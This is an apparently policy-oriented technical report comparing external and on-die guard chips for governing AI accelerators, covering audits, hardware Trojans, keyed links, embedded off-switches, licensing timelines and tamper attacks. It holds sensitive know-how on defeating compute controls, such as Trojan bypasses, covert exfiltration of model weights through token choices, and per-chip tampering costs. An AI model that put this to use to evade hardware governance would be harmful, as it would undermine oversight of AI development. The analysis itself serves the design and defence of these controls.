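T is a hidden signal that turns on when a secret number arrives. It lets the link run without permission, even though the guard block is exactly as published and passes every test. Auditors would have to trace G, the guard block's permission signal, to the circuit it controls and confirm that nothing else can switch that circuit on. They would also have to check the debugging controls, clock, reset line and power supply, because a fault in any of these could make the block skip a step.

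Scanning is also harder. Every chip with Caliptra contains the same logic, but each manufacturer arranges it differently on the die, so auditors need the manufacturer's layout for the block and its surroundings. They also have to destroy an expensive accelerator for each scan. A manufacturer might share part of the layout under a confidentiality agreement, but no one else could then check the auditors' findings.

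If an audit finds a flaw in a built-in block, fixing it may mean delaying or replacing the whole AI chip, or changing its supply chain. Baker and colleagues point out that such fixes go against the chip maker's commercial interests. Separate verification hardware avoids this conflict.

A built-in block has one auditing advantage, because a physical attacker with reasonable skill can bypass some of the checks that a separate root of trust makes, for instance by inserting a device on the wires that connect it to the board. The Caliptra specification gives this as a reason for embedding the root of trust in the chip. An audit of a separate guard therefore has to cover its wiring in each server, and that wiring may change after the auditor leaves.

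### The accelerator still needs an audit

Moving the guard outside does not get rid of the hidden gate. When an arrangement relies on encryption alone, the accelerator's link circuit decides whether to accept data, and a Trojan could make it do this:

accept = (valid tag) OR T

With the secret number, the owner could send plaintext from any chip to any other. Even a flawless, perfectly audited external guard would not be involved in the exchange and could not detect it.

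Auditors must therefore also examine the accelerator's four security functions. They can look for plaintext refusal, key storage and the firmware check in particular circuits. The fourth function, leaving no other data path open, depends on the entire chip, so auditors can't verify it by studying one open block. On the H100, for example, Gu and colleagues could still read 1,042 register fields, and auditors would have to show that none of them provides a way around the links.

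A separate guard removes the rule-checking logic from the accelerator's audit. This avoids a long review if the rules need a workload classifier, but saves little work if they need only a licence check, which is tiny compared with the link circuits and data paths that the auditors must inspect anyway. For a licence check, an external guard could even make the total audit larger, because it adds a second chip with its own designers, masks and packaging, and a pairing procedure that both chips must perform correctly.

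Separate auditing is a strong argument for an inline guard that shares an enclosure with the accelerator, but a weak one for a guard that relies on the accelerator to refuse plaintext. The shared enclosure reduces auditing work much more because the owner can't reach the accelerator's links to exploit a hidden way of accepting plaintext. The auditors can concentrate on the guard and the enclosure, unless the rules depend on what the accelerator computed.

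The value of the audit also depends on who distrusts whom. A government regulating companies at home may trust the accelerator's manufacturer and worry only about the owners. It could accept the manufacturer's assurances that the accelerator refuses plaintext, and a public audit of the guard would mainly reassure the owners that the guard wasn't spying on them. A rival government might suspect that the manufacturer would help its own country cheat. Auditing the guard would do little to ease that suspicion while the accelerator remained closed to inspection.

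### Combining several kinds of check

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys attacks and defences from chip design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) says this conclusion applies to highly capable adversaries and cites three of the attacks, none of which can be patched once the chips are in use.

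Each attack defeats a different part of an audit. A malicious circuit block from an outside supplier corrupts the design, so a scan would show that the chip matches its blueprint. A dopant-level Trojan changes the silicon but not the design. In package-level substitution, someone puts a different die inside the package, so checks at the foundry would miss it.

Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend layers of defence, with the most demanding checks for the most critical chips. They also propose neutral verification bodies and ways for companies to share evidence without exposing their secrets. A guard chip would suit the strictest checks because it is small and important. But an accelerator that has to refuse plaintext is just as critical to the guarantee, so it needs equally strict checks.

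Work on checking whole packages is also under way. The Caliptra sessions that CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced for an October industry summit included "package-aware integrity and package-granular attestation". Whole-package checks matter for accelerators because one package can contain several dies, and a genuine guard block on one die does not prove that the others are genuine.

### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

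Cankaya and colleagues, whose design the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, try to avoid the audit problem altogether. In their design, the Prover owns the data centre and wants to show that it ran only the work it declared, and the Verifier checks that claim. Each side supplies processors it trusts, neither has to trust the other's, and the parts they share are mostly glass.

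A passive optical splitter divides the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. It contains no processor or firmware, and optical isolators stop a receiver from sending anything back. The design uses splitters inside a "Secure Gateway Device" on the links between the data centre and the outside world. Traffic leaving the data centre goes through these steps:

1. A processor rewrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as padding and arbitrary identification numbers. It sets some to fixed values and others to random ones.
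2. The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. Another processor computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.
4. A splitter gives the Prover a copy of what the Verifier receives. The Prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has leaked out.
5. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes and asks for the original data. The Prover sends it to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that the results match, without showing the data to the Verifier.

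The random values in step 1 must not come from one side alone, because that side could use them to send messages. Instead, each side picks a number and publishes a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, A and B, and the device uses A ⊕ B, which is random if either side chose at random. Both sides check through splitters that the device uses A ⊕ B.

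This gives external equipment an advantage that is missing from the redundancy argument. Two parties that distrust each other can both observe a fibre between separate devices, but neither can easily observe a wire inside a die. The method also does not rely on the accelerator to refuse plaintext, because guards and inspectors make sure no other cable leaves the building.

The gateway can't monitor computation inside the data centre. An owner could run a secret training job there, and nothing would appear at the boundary until the results had to leave. The gateway also can't enforce a limit on cluster size, because it doesn't control the internal links. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the internal network and measuring how heavily the accelerators are being used.

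Results can also leave inside permitted traffic. A language model often has several acceptable next words, and an owner could manipulate the choices to encode a message. Replaying the computation catches most of this, but small numerical differences between runs leave room for about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculated the leak for 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

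200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak out in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the owner controls every output and the accelerators run at full capacity. Making the computation exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and some software already achieves this repeatability under fixed conditions. Faking hardware failures would leak only roughly 1,000 bits a day. Radio signals, power lines and heat could also carry data out, and the gateway monitors none of them.

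Nobody has yet tested the complete device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. But other researchers have built packet-rewriting hardware that works at the higher speed.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a related plan that also relies on repeated computation and cross-checks to evaluate the evidence. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the owner show that a statement was true without revealing the data behind it, could later replace these methods. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, inspectors check the wiring but don't have to examine silicon in depth. These designs replace much of the chip audit with continuous security at the building. That suits agreements in which inspectors can visit and violations have consequences,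 but it does not create a chip that stops working when its owner breaks the rules.

### Nvidia's objection to built-in controls

Whether to build the controls would remain an open question even after a successful audit. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes hardware that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. The company argues that a kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack, and that a hardwired one would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". It does not object to optional software that users control.

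Nvidia's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could access them using stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the existence of the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

The complaint about a single point of attack applies to an external guard as much as to a built-in one. If accelerators stop without a licence or a session key, whoever can withhold either has a kill switch. A flaw in one widely used guard could let an attacker shut down many data centres at once. Requiring several governments' signatures makes deliberate misuse harder, but doesn't help if the flaw lets the attacker bypass the signature check.

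The complaint about permanence is weaker against an external guard, because the owner may be able to replace a faulty one. But the accelerator is hardwired not to work without a guard, and the user can't remove that control.

Nvidia's case is strongest against a hidden switch, whereas the flexHEG proposals call for a guard whose existence and design are public. Making the guard public does not mean that the accelerator's owner consents to it. An owner who chooses to prove something to a customer has consented to the guard's work, but one whose government requires the guard may not have. This applies whether the guard is a separate processor or part of the accelerator.

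The Clipper comparison counts more against an external guard that supplies link keys than against a simple licence check on the accelerator die. The guard holds keys that can decrypt the owner's traffic, so a backdoor in it could expose model weights and training data. A licence check needs only a public key and a date, and can block a job without being able to read it.

Nvidia accepts some controls that a chip's owner can't override. The H100 already rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed, and the company helped found Caliptra, which puts a root of trust inside the chip. Those features protect the customer and leave the manufacturer in charge of its own firmware. A guard would use similar circuits to enforce other people's rules against the customer, and an audit can't resolve the disagreement over whether a chip should do that.

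## Guards built into the accelerator die or package

According to step 5 of the redundancy argument, an external guard's only advantages over a built-in one are in updates and audits. Whether this is true depends on the type of built-in guard. A manufacturer could load guard firmware onto the accelerator's existing processors, add new circuits to the die, put a small separate die (a chiplet) in the package, or use logic inside the high-bandwidth memory.

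### Where a built-in guard could go

New firmware is the only one of these options that could be installed on chips already in use. Nvidia's GPU System Processor, which runs the H100's control firmware, can access the whole chip, including the memory controllers, according to a talk that Petrie and Aarne cite. New control firmware could block work from starting without a current licence. It could also read the accelerator's performance counters. On the H100, these record arithmetic operations, NVLink and PCIe traffic, memory accesses and power, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari considers the counters the cheapest starting point for measuring use, but also the weakest against a determined owner. They were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces.

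A dedicated guard block on the die gives designers the most freedom, because they can connect it to any signal and let it switch off any circuit, such as a link or a group of computing units. The foundry prints the block from the same masks as the rest of the accelerator, so thieves cannot divert accelerators that don't yet have guards.

Placing the block in the data path is harder. Between an H100's die and its memory, it would have to handle 3,000 gigabytes per second, and it would take up space where the layout affects memory delays. Petrie and Aarne prefer a guard that reads from a simple buffer on the path and controls the encryption engine, while the accelerator's designers remain responsible for the fast circuits around it.

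A chiplet has its own masks, so one company could design it and another could put it in several accelerators. It receives only the signals that the accelerator's designers send to it across the package. If the links pass through the chiplet, it can block them itself. If they bypass it, the main die must carry out its commands, and the pairing problem recurs inside the package. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that components could compare identifiers and not operate in a new combination.

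High-bandwidth memory has little or no programmable logic, but Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some so that certain calculations can happen without the data leaving the memory. A guard there could read a model's weights directly, take snapshots and repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations. It could also make the accelerator useless for any large model by blocking reads and writes. However, it would not be able to identify which outside chip had sent the data. An accelerator also has several stacks of memory, so the guards in them would have to combine the data they collected.

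| Location | Data the guard sees | What it can block | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing processors | Chip state, memory and commands from the host | New work, and any link that firmware controls | The accelerator's manufacturer, which must sign the firmware |
| Block on the die | Any signal that designers connect to it | Any circuit that designers make depend on it | The manufacturer, for a new chip design |
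| Chiplet in the package | Signals sent to it across the package | Links that pass through it, or functions that need its permission | The manufacturer and the chiplet's supplier |
| Logic in the memory | Weights and other data in its own stack | Reads and writes | The memory makers, and probably the accelerator's manufacturer |

All four options depend on companies that already supply parts of the accelerator. A government could require their help, but an independent laboratory could not install any of these guards by itself.

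### The RAND and CNAS proposals

The best-known early proposals put the rules in the accelerator itself. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published two designs that it hoped would qualify chips for exemptions from US export controls. O'Gara and colleagues, including Gabriel Kulp, the RAND report's first author, later summarised both.

In the first design, Fixed Set, the manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod, and each one communicates at high speed only with the others in that pod. A related proposal began with a request for comment from the US export-control agency and, according to Ansari, would have limited traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At that rate, the 70 gigabytes of weights in a 35-billion-parameter model would take at least 70 seconds to transfer. The H100's NVLink could carry them in less than a tenth of a second.

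This restriction would hamper ordinary large-scale training, which exchanges data constantly. It would do less against methods that exchange data rarely, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A fixed pod is also awkward to repair, because replacing a failed chip changes the set of chips in the pod.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version. Each accelerator has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them, and limits how many it can connect to. Only an authorised body can change the limit. They suggest enforcing such a limit by encrypting all traffic that leaves the accelerator and controlling who receives the decryption keys. Petrie and Aarne also list Fixed Set among the uses of encrypted links. Externally keyed links are therefore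 partly a way to implement a rule that RAND had planned to build into the chips.

In RAND's other design, offline licensing, a licence permits a certain amount of work, a meter counts that work, and the chip slows to 1% of its normal computing performance when the licence runs out. Intel has already sold a related product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features when a customer buys a licence.

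In May 2024 Petrie worked out a version that could use the accelerator's existing firmware protections. O'Gara and colleagues explain how it stops three simple frauds: a signature prevents the owner from forging a licence, a device number prevents using it on another chip, and a rising licence number prevents using it twice. Petrie proposed metering clock cycles, which are easy to count and roughly track the number of operations in AI training.

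*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in the same month as RAND's report, argued that export controls had to be broad to work on their own, that this harmed American chip companies, and that security features on the chips could help. A regulator could issue licences that expired and then refuse to renew them. Tim Fist, one of the report's three authors, suggested in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) that a chip could also let a developer deploy a model only if the model had reached a required score in a safety evaluation. That needs much more than a licence check, because something has to confirm that the developer ran the right evaluation on the right model.

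Later work produced more proposals but no deployed system. In December 2024, CNAS called for public research funding and a commercial incentive. The US government would define a set of security and governance features and exempt exported hardware that had them from new restrictions. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes.

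### Embedded off-switches

A firmware licence check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes replacing it with thousands of independent "security blocks" spread across the die. Each block controls a small piece of essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data according to the first bit of an address. If enough of these pieces stop working, the accelerator's results are useless, so an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

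The blocks work as a dead man's switch, which means that the chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission. A regulator has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room, but it can stop sending licences. The procedure has six steps:

1. When the chip powers on, every block sets its usage allowance to zero and disables the logic it controls.
2. Each block generates a random nonce, and the chip's ordinary circuits collect the nonces and send them out.
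3. The owner passes the nonces to an authoriser, such as a regulator, which signs a licence for each one.
4. The chip delivers each licence to its block, which checks the signature and confirms that the licence contains its current nonce.
5. If both are correct, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one each time its logic performs an operation.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables its logic until another valid licence arrives.

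As in pairing, the fresh nonces prevent replay, so an owner cannot reuse yesterday's licence. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible values. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block uses two licences a day for five years. The authoriser will have signed about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any of them is:

36 × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

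The paper's printed calculation uses 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give 3.6 trillion licences, but its stated total of 36 trillion is correct for 10,000 blocks per chip.

To check signatures, each block uses ECDSA, a common public-key method. Petrie cites a compact ECDSA circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator needs only about 70, and the logic that the block controls can be equally simple. For 10,000 blocks, the share of an H100's 80 billion transistors is:

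(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The area is therefore small, although fitting so many blocks around the accelerator's other circuits would complicate the physical design. Handling the licences could be a bigger burden, because a cluster of 16,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would need 160 million signatures per round. Petrie estimates that each accelerator would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would total 160 kilobytes. Either amount could worry the operator of a data centre with no outside connection, because a message could be disguised as random numbers.

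Petrie also suggests varying the design between blocks so that one flaw does not unlock them all. Some blocks could replace random nonces with a block number and a counter stored in microscopic fuses; 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. Others could use AES with a secret key shared in advance.

A third kind uses no cryptography. The factory gives the block and the authoriser the same 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 bits, or half. They would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 selected bits, which would take roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year with an enforced delay of one second per attempt.

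Embedded off-switches enforce permission to run but do not distinguish between workloads. A block subtracts one from its allowance for each addition, whether that addition is part of a weather simulation or a forbidden training run. The block also has no information about which other chips are involved. Petrie suggests licences for particular models or approved workloads as future work, but his published circuits cannot enforce them.

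The authoriser can still apply complicated rules when it decides whether to issue a licence. It could demand an inspection, a log or a safety test, and change those demands every month without altering the chip. This weakens the argument that a guard should be external so that it can be updated, because even a fixed circuit can enforce changing decisions made elsewhere. Petrie's design permanently wires the authoriser's public key into the circuit during manufacture. The chip therefore holds no secret for an attacker to extract, but nobody can transfer licensing power to a new key after the chip leaves the factory.

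### Separate enforcement on the same chip

A guard on the accelerator die can be separate from the processor that runs the owner's programs. Asmussen, Haas and colleagues (2026) at the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden built *TeeM3*, which separates enforcement from the processing cores while keeping both on one chip. They divided the chip into tiles, each containing a processor core, an accelerator or memory. A small hardware unit connects each tile to the on-chip network. No channels exist at the start, and a tile can communicate only through the channels that its unit allows.

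The unit checks each memory request against a stored list of address ranges and the tile that owns each one. If a tile requests data in a range that another tile owns, the unit blocks the request. A separate lock protects the channels. The operating system can propose a change to a locked tile's connections, but the program on that tile must accept it. Neither mechanism depends on the type of processor, so the same unit works for an ordinary core and for an encryption accelerator.

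Asmussen and colleagues kept the more complicated decisions out of these units. Firmware on a separate root-of-trust tile decides whether another program may share a memory range, and erases the memory before reuse. They thought enforcing such policies in hardware would be "complex and inflexible".

In tests on an FPGA with eight processing tiles and two memory tiles, the checks slowed memory-heavy programs by less than 1.5%. Access to the fast memory inside a tile slowed by up to 20%, because the check takes longer than the access. In three realistic tasks with encryption and hashing accelerators, the overhead was below 5%, and a database ran no slower. The unit used 57% as much programmable logic as the smaller type of processor core and 18% as much as the larger one.

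These results show that separate enforcement is feasible on one chip, but not that it would work at the speed of an AI accelerator. The cores ran at 80 to 100 megahertz, and the intended uses include industrial robots and medical devices. TeeM3 also protects programs from the operating system, whereas a governed accelerator would have to protect a government's interests from the chip's owner. In TeeM3, the operating system can unlock a tile by resetting it, which ends the protected program and frees the tile for other work. A governed accelerator would have to restart with its tiles locked and allow only the guard's firmware to unlock them.

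### Data access, computing power and reuse

A built-in guard generally has better access to data. An inline guard outside the package can monitor only the data entering and leaving the accelerator. A guard plugged into a PCIe slot could read the memory directly, but only at the speed of the link. Copying all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory at 128 gigabytes per second takes about 0.6 seconds. The accelerator can exchange nearly 1,900 gigabytes with its memory in that time, so the copy would mix older and newer contents unless the job paused. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify these reads, because the data passes through several other components.

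Computing power favours a separate processor if the rules concern workloads. Petrie and Aarne's target, the power of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing units, is about 0.5% of the total. Suppose a guard repeats a random 1/192 of the accelerator's operations, and the owner has falsified m of them. The chance that it misses every false one is:

(191/192)ᵐ

If the owner falsified 100 operations, the guard would miss all of them 59% of the time. With 1,000, that falls to about 0.5%. The guard must receive the true inputs, and the owner must not be able to predict which operations the guard will repeat.

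A block with that much power might fit on the die, but the guard may need more. Petrie and Aarne want it to store months of logs, and they roughly estimate that each accelerator would add 10 kilobytes of operation records per second. Three months of records would take up about 78 gigabytes, so a built-in guard would need storage outside the die and a way to detect changes to the stored logs. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model could review the logs for disguised workloads, possibly on separate secure hardware. An external processor could be large enough for this and serve several accelerators, and the owner could replace it when the checks became more demanding.

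Step 5 omits this advantage, which matters for complicated rules but not for a licence check. A larger processor is of little use without good data, so it may be best to gather evidence in one place and analyse it in another.

An external guard is also easier to reuse across accelerator makes, provided it can treat the accelerator as a black box. A guard in a network card could work with chips from several companies, because the card already connects to them in a standard way. O'Gara and colleagues think this flexibility is increasingly valuable as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI develop their own accelerators. But engineers would have to adapt a built-in guard to each company's chip, and the more deeply they integrated it, the less of the work they could reuse.

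The difference is smaller for a self-contained block. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open guard block would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, and suggest that a version for network cards could later go into other components. Guards in memory might also transfer well between accelerators, because all the leading ones use high-bandwidth memory.

An external guard that relies on accelerators refusing plaintext is harder to reuse. Every accelerator it works with must have a compatible encryption engine, accept keys from the guard and refuse all other connections. Even if the guard chip is the same everywhere, each manufacturer has to build and maintain these features in its own accelerators.

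### How long each option would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that new silicon would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, made up of 1 to 4 years for design changes and the 2.7 to 3.9 years that older chips stay useful at the frontier. They count from when a manufacturer starts serious work on the change, so if that work began in January 2027, the period would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

How long older chips stay useful depends on how fast the industry grows. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Petrie and Aarne used, found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If that continued and every new chip had a guard, the older chips would provide about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, they would take about five and a half years to shrink to a tenth, which would delay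 the effect of a built-in guard.

Petrie and Aarne think deploying a guard built into the accelerator die or package could take 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward. If it isn't, everyone must wait for the accelerator designers to include the guard in a new product. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which a project starting now would miss either way. Firmware updates and retrofits avoid the wait for a new product because they can change accelerators that are already in data centres.

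CNAS made a similar estimate for new silicon in 2024. According to Ansari, it expected development to take 18 months to 4 years and wide deployment another 4 years.

| Route | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Built-in guard in new silicon (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Built-in guard in new silicon (CNAS) | 5.5–8 years |
| Firmware update or retrofit, if integration is easy | 2–4 years |
| External guard with plaintext refusal, if refusal needs new silicon | 3.7–7.9 years |

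A retrofitted external guard therefore has a lead of roughly two to four years over a new block on the die. Step 5 leaves out this advantage too, and it could be decisive if governments needed controls soon. The retrofit has no such lead over built-in guards that run as firmware on the accelerator's existing processors, because these belong to the same 2-to-4-year estimate. Its remaining advantage over firmware is that a third party may be able to develop it without the accelerator maker's signature, although the third party would still need the data-centre operator's help.

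An external guard that depends on the accelerator refusing plaintext loses its time advantage if that refusal requires new silicon. The guard chip might be ready in two years, but it could not control the links of any accelerator that still accepted plaintext. The H100 has no encryption on NVLink, so making it permanently refuse plaintext while running its links at full speed would almost certainly require a new chip. Blackwell has encryption engines, and Nvidia might be able to make encryption compulsory through firmware. If that proved secure enough, the faster estimate could apply, though the same firmware could also contain a licence check.

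An inline guard in a shared enclosure is still the leading option, because it does not need the accelerator to reject anything. However, its deployment may be delayed until a suitable enclosure is available. Petrie and Aarne think a basic tamper-evident design could be ready in 1 to 3 years. A guard in the network card would be the easiest to retrofit, but the enclosure would then have to surround the whole rack to contain the rack's NVLink traffic.

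### A fixed enforcement block with a separate policy processor

The die is the best place to enforce limits on what an accelerator may do, because a block there can control the links and computing units directly. Deciding those limits needs different hardware, a general-purpose processor whose rules can be changed and whose capacity may have to grow.

A mixed design divides the work accordingly. It puts a small, fixed enforcement block on the accelerator die and makes it obey a separate policy processor. Ansari proposes a different kind of hybrid, with adapted performance counters for cooperative companies at home and enclosed guard processors where more assurance is necessary. In the mixed design, both parts work on the same accelerator:

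1. At start-up, the enforcement block keeps the links and computing units off.
2. It sends the policy processor a fresh nonce, along with a signed count of the operations and bytes since the last permission.
3. The policy processor applies the current rules. If it approves, it returns a signed permission that contains the nonce and states which chips may connect and how much work they may do.
4. The block checks the permission, turns on what it allows and starts counting.
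5. When the permission runs out, the block turns everything off again.

The policy processor decides what to permit, so the block only needs to check that a permission is valid, compare a few numbers and control some switches. Petrie's security blocks already do most of this in about 40,000 transistors each, although they do not control connections to other chips. TeeM3 divides the work similarly, with simple comparisons in hardware and memory-sharing policies in firmware on another tile.

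Externally keyed links are an example of the mixed design. The encryption engine, which rejects plaintext, is the enforcement block, the external guard is the policy processor, and the session key is the permission.

| Design | Fixed enforcement on the die | Who decides | Form of permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded Off-Switches | Thousands of security blocks | The authoriser | A signed licence for a fresh nonce | Essential logic stops |
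| TeeM3, for shared memory | A unit beside each tile | Firmware on the root-of-trust tile | An entry in the unit's list | The unit refuses the request |
| Externally keyed links | Encryption engines that refuse plaintext | The external guard | A session key | The link carries no usable data |

Step 4 is therefore partly right. An accelerator that refuses plaintext already does a guard's enforcement, while the external chip decides what to allow. A fixed cap on cluster size or a licence check requires so little decision-making that a separate chip hardly seems worthwhile. For rules about workloads, a separate policy processor can do work that would be difficult to fit on the die.

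The comparison also suggests an improvement to keyed links. A session key controls which chips can communicate, but not how much work they do. If the accelerator also had a few blocks that counted operations, the guard could send an allowance of operations with each key. The accelerator would stop when the allowance ran out, even if its link to the host stayed open, so the guard could also limit jobs that fit on one chip.

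The policy processor could be a chiplet in the package, another block on the die or a machine that serves a whole rack, as long as it sends permissions in a format that the enforcement block accepts. If manufacturers agreed on that format, one policy processor could work with several makes of accelerator. Each manufacturer would still have to put the enforcement block in its own chips, so the mixed design would take as long to deploy as any other new silicon unless existing encryption engines could serve as the enforcement block.

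## Tampering, diversion and the chance that each design fails

An external guard adds a chip and a connection that an attacker can target. A built-in guard adds neither, but it shares silicon, and often firmware, with the accelerator it has to control. Which is more likely to fail depends mostly on who the attacker is and how many accelerators they need.

### Signals on a board and signals inside a die

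Petrie and Aarne expect signals that stay inside a chip to be much harder to alter than signals that leave it. Petrie adds that the circuits on the most advanced chips are finer than most common editing tools can resolve. O'Gara and colleagues report that the electron microscopes and ion beams attackers would need are getting cheaper, so this protection may weaken.

The risk from tampering with the board's wiring depends on what the wiring carries. If it carries only session keys, encrypted under the pairing, an attacker who cuts it just leaves the accelerator without keys. Wiring that carries measurements is a bigger problem, because encrypting the wire doesn't help if false data enters before the encryption.

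Petrie and Aarne also warn that a retrofitted guard may be easier to separate from its accelerator. An accelerator designed without a guard doesn't need one to run, so only the enclosure holds the two together.

### Accelerators that go missing before they have a guard

Thieves can divert an accelerator before a separate guard is installed. A guard on the accelerator's own die avoids this problem because the foundry makes the two together. Pairing the accelerator with a separate guard may also solve it, depending on what the accelerator can do before it is paired.

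| When the accelerator goes missing | What the thief has, with an external guard | What the thief has, with a guard on the die |
|---|---|---|
| Before pairing, if chips work until someone pairs them | An unrestricted accelerator | An accelerator with its guard |
| Before pairing, if chips start locked | An unusable accelerator, unless the thief can authorise a pairing | An accelerator with its guard |
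| After pairing, without the guard | An unusable accelerator, if the host link also needs a key | Not possible |
| After pairing, with the guard | An accelerator that works within the rules until its permission expires | The same |

The accelerator must therefore leave the foundry locked, and its first pairing must require an authorised signature, or a thief could supply a fake guard. But the manufacturer has to test each chip before selling it, so the chip needs a mode that works without a guard, and the manufacturer must permanently disable that mode after testing. A built-in guard has the same weakness if testers can switch it off.

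The accelerator enforces all these conditions itself, so pairing at the factory makes a stolen accelerator useless only if that enforcement holds.

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* leaves the security of the assembly chain, including transit between factories, outside its scope. It suggests keeping tamper sensors powered during shipment, much as shippers keep food refrigerated. This protects a finished unit but not an accelerator that has not yet been fitted with its guard. Rebuilding hardware on an industrial scale is also realistic. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centres.

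### One flaw for every chip, or one attack per chip

An attack on N accelerators costs roughly:

cost = R + N × m

R is the cost of working out the attack, and m is the cost of repeating it on each chip. As an invented example, if R is $20 million and physical tampering costs $20,000 per chip, unlocking 16,000 accelerators would cost $340 million. If the same research instead revealed a firmware flaw that the owner could exploit by loading a file, m would be close to zero and the total would stay near $20 million.

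Petrie designed his off-switches mainly to resist a covert project to unlock at least 10,000 chips on a budget of about $1 billion. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, including research, so defeating the physical defences has to cost more than that per chip.

Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. Companies avoiding a rule would mostly look for weak firmware and loopholes. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can edit circuits or reverse-engineer a chip, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips one at a time economically implausible even for them. The greater danger from a state is a backdoor added during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run.

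Petrie and Aarne are less confident that physical attacks won't scale. A state that didn't need to hide could assign thousands of experts to the problem and set up a systematic process for disabling guards. Its success would depend on its equipment, how long each chip took and how many chips survived.

A flaw in plaintext refusal weakens any design that relies on it, wherever the guard is. The flaw may also be permanent. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that chip makers must design features such as link encryption and tamper protection into the silicon before tapeout, when the final design goes to the foundry.

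A flaw in the guard itself can affect every chip that uses the same design. O'Gara and colleagues recommend varied designs, so that an attacker who defeats one gains only a fraction of all chips. Built-in guards from different manufacturers would probably vary without anyone planning it. Using one external guard with many makes of accelerator saves engineering and auditing work, but a single mistake in it could then free all of them from its control. A standard open block inside every accelerator would carry the same risk.

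Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, is most useful against these shared flaws. Davidad points to a project at DARPA, the American military research agency, which showed between 2013 and 2017 that software can be free of exploitable bugs. Attacks through the supply chain or on the physical hardware remain possible. A small guard, on either chip, is more practical to verify than all of an accelerator's firmware.

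A high cost of tampering with each chip also protects some rules better than others. Unlicensed frontier training takes thousands of accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to steal a model's weights.

### How strong the best enclosures are

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices that held its highest rating, level 4, as of April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers have broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, so the lack of a public break is weak evidence of strength.

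Expert opinion has also become less optimistic. In their August 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues thought it "unclear" whether states could compromise the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states "can likely compromise" them. Neither team could estimate the cost of breaking each additional device, which matters most for a large cluster.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind. It describes tamper resistance against states as an active area of research, and cites estimates from leading firms that development will take 18 months to 4 years.

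The level 4 devices also protect small cryptographic processors, whereas one Nvidia B200 accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat. According to O'Gara and colleagues, nobody has extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips, and much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers.

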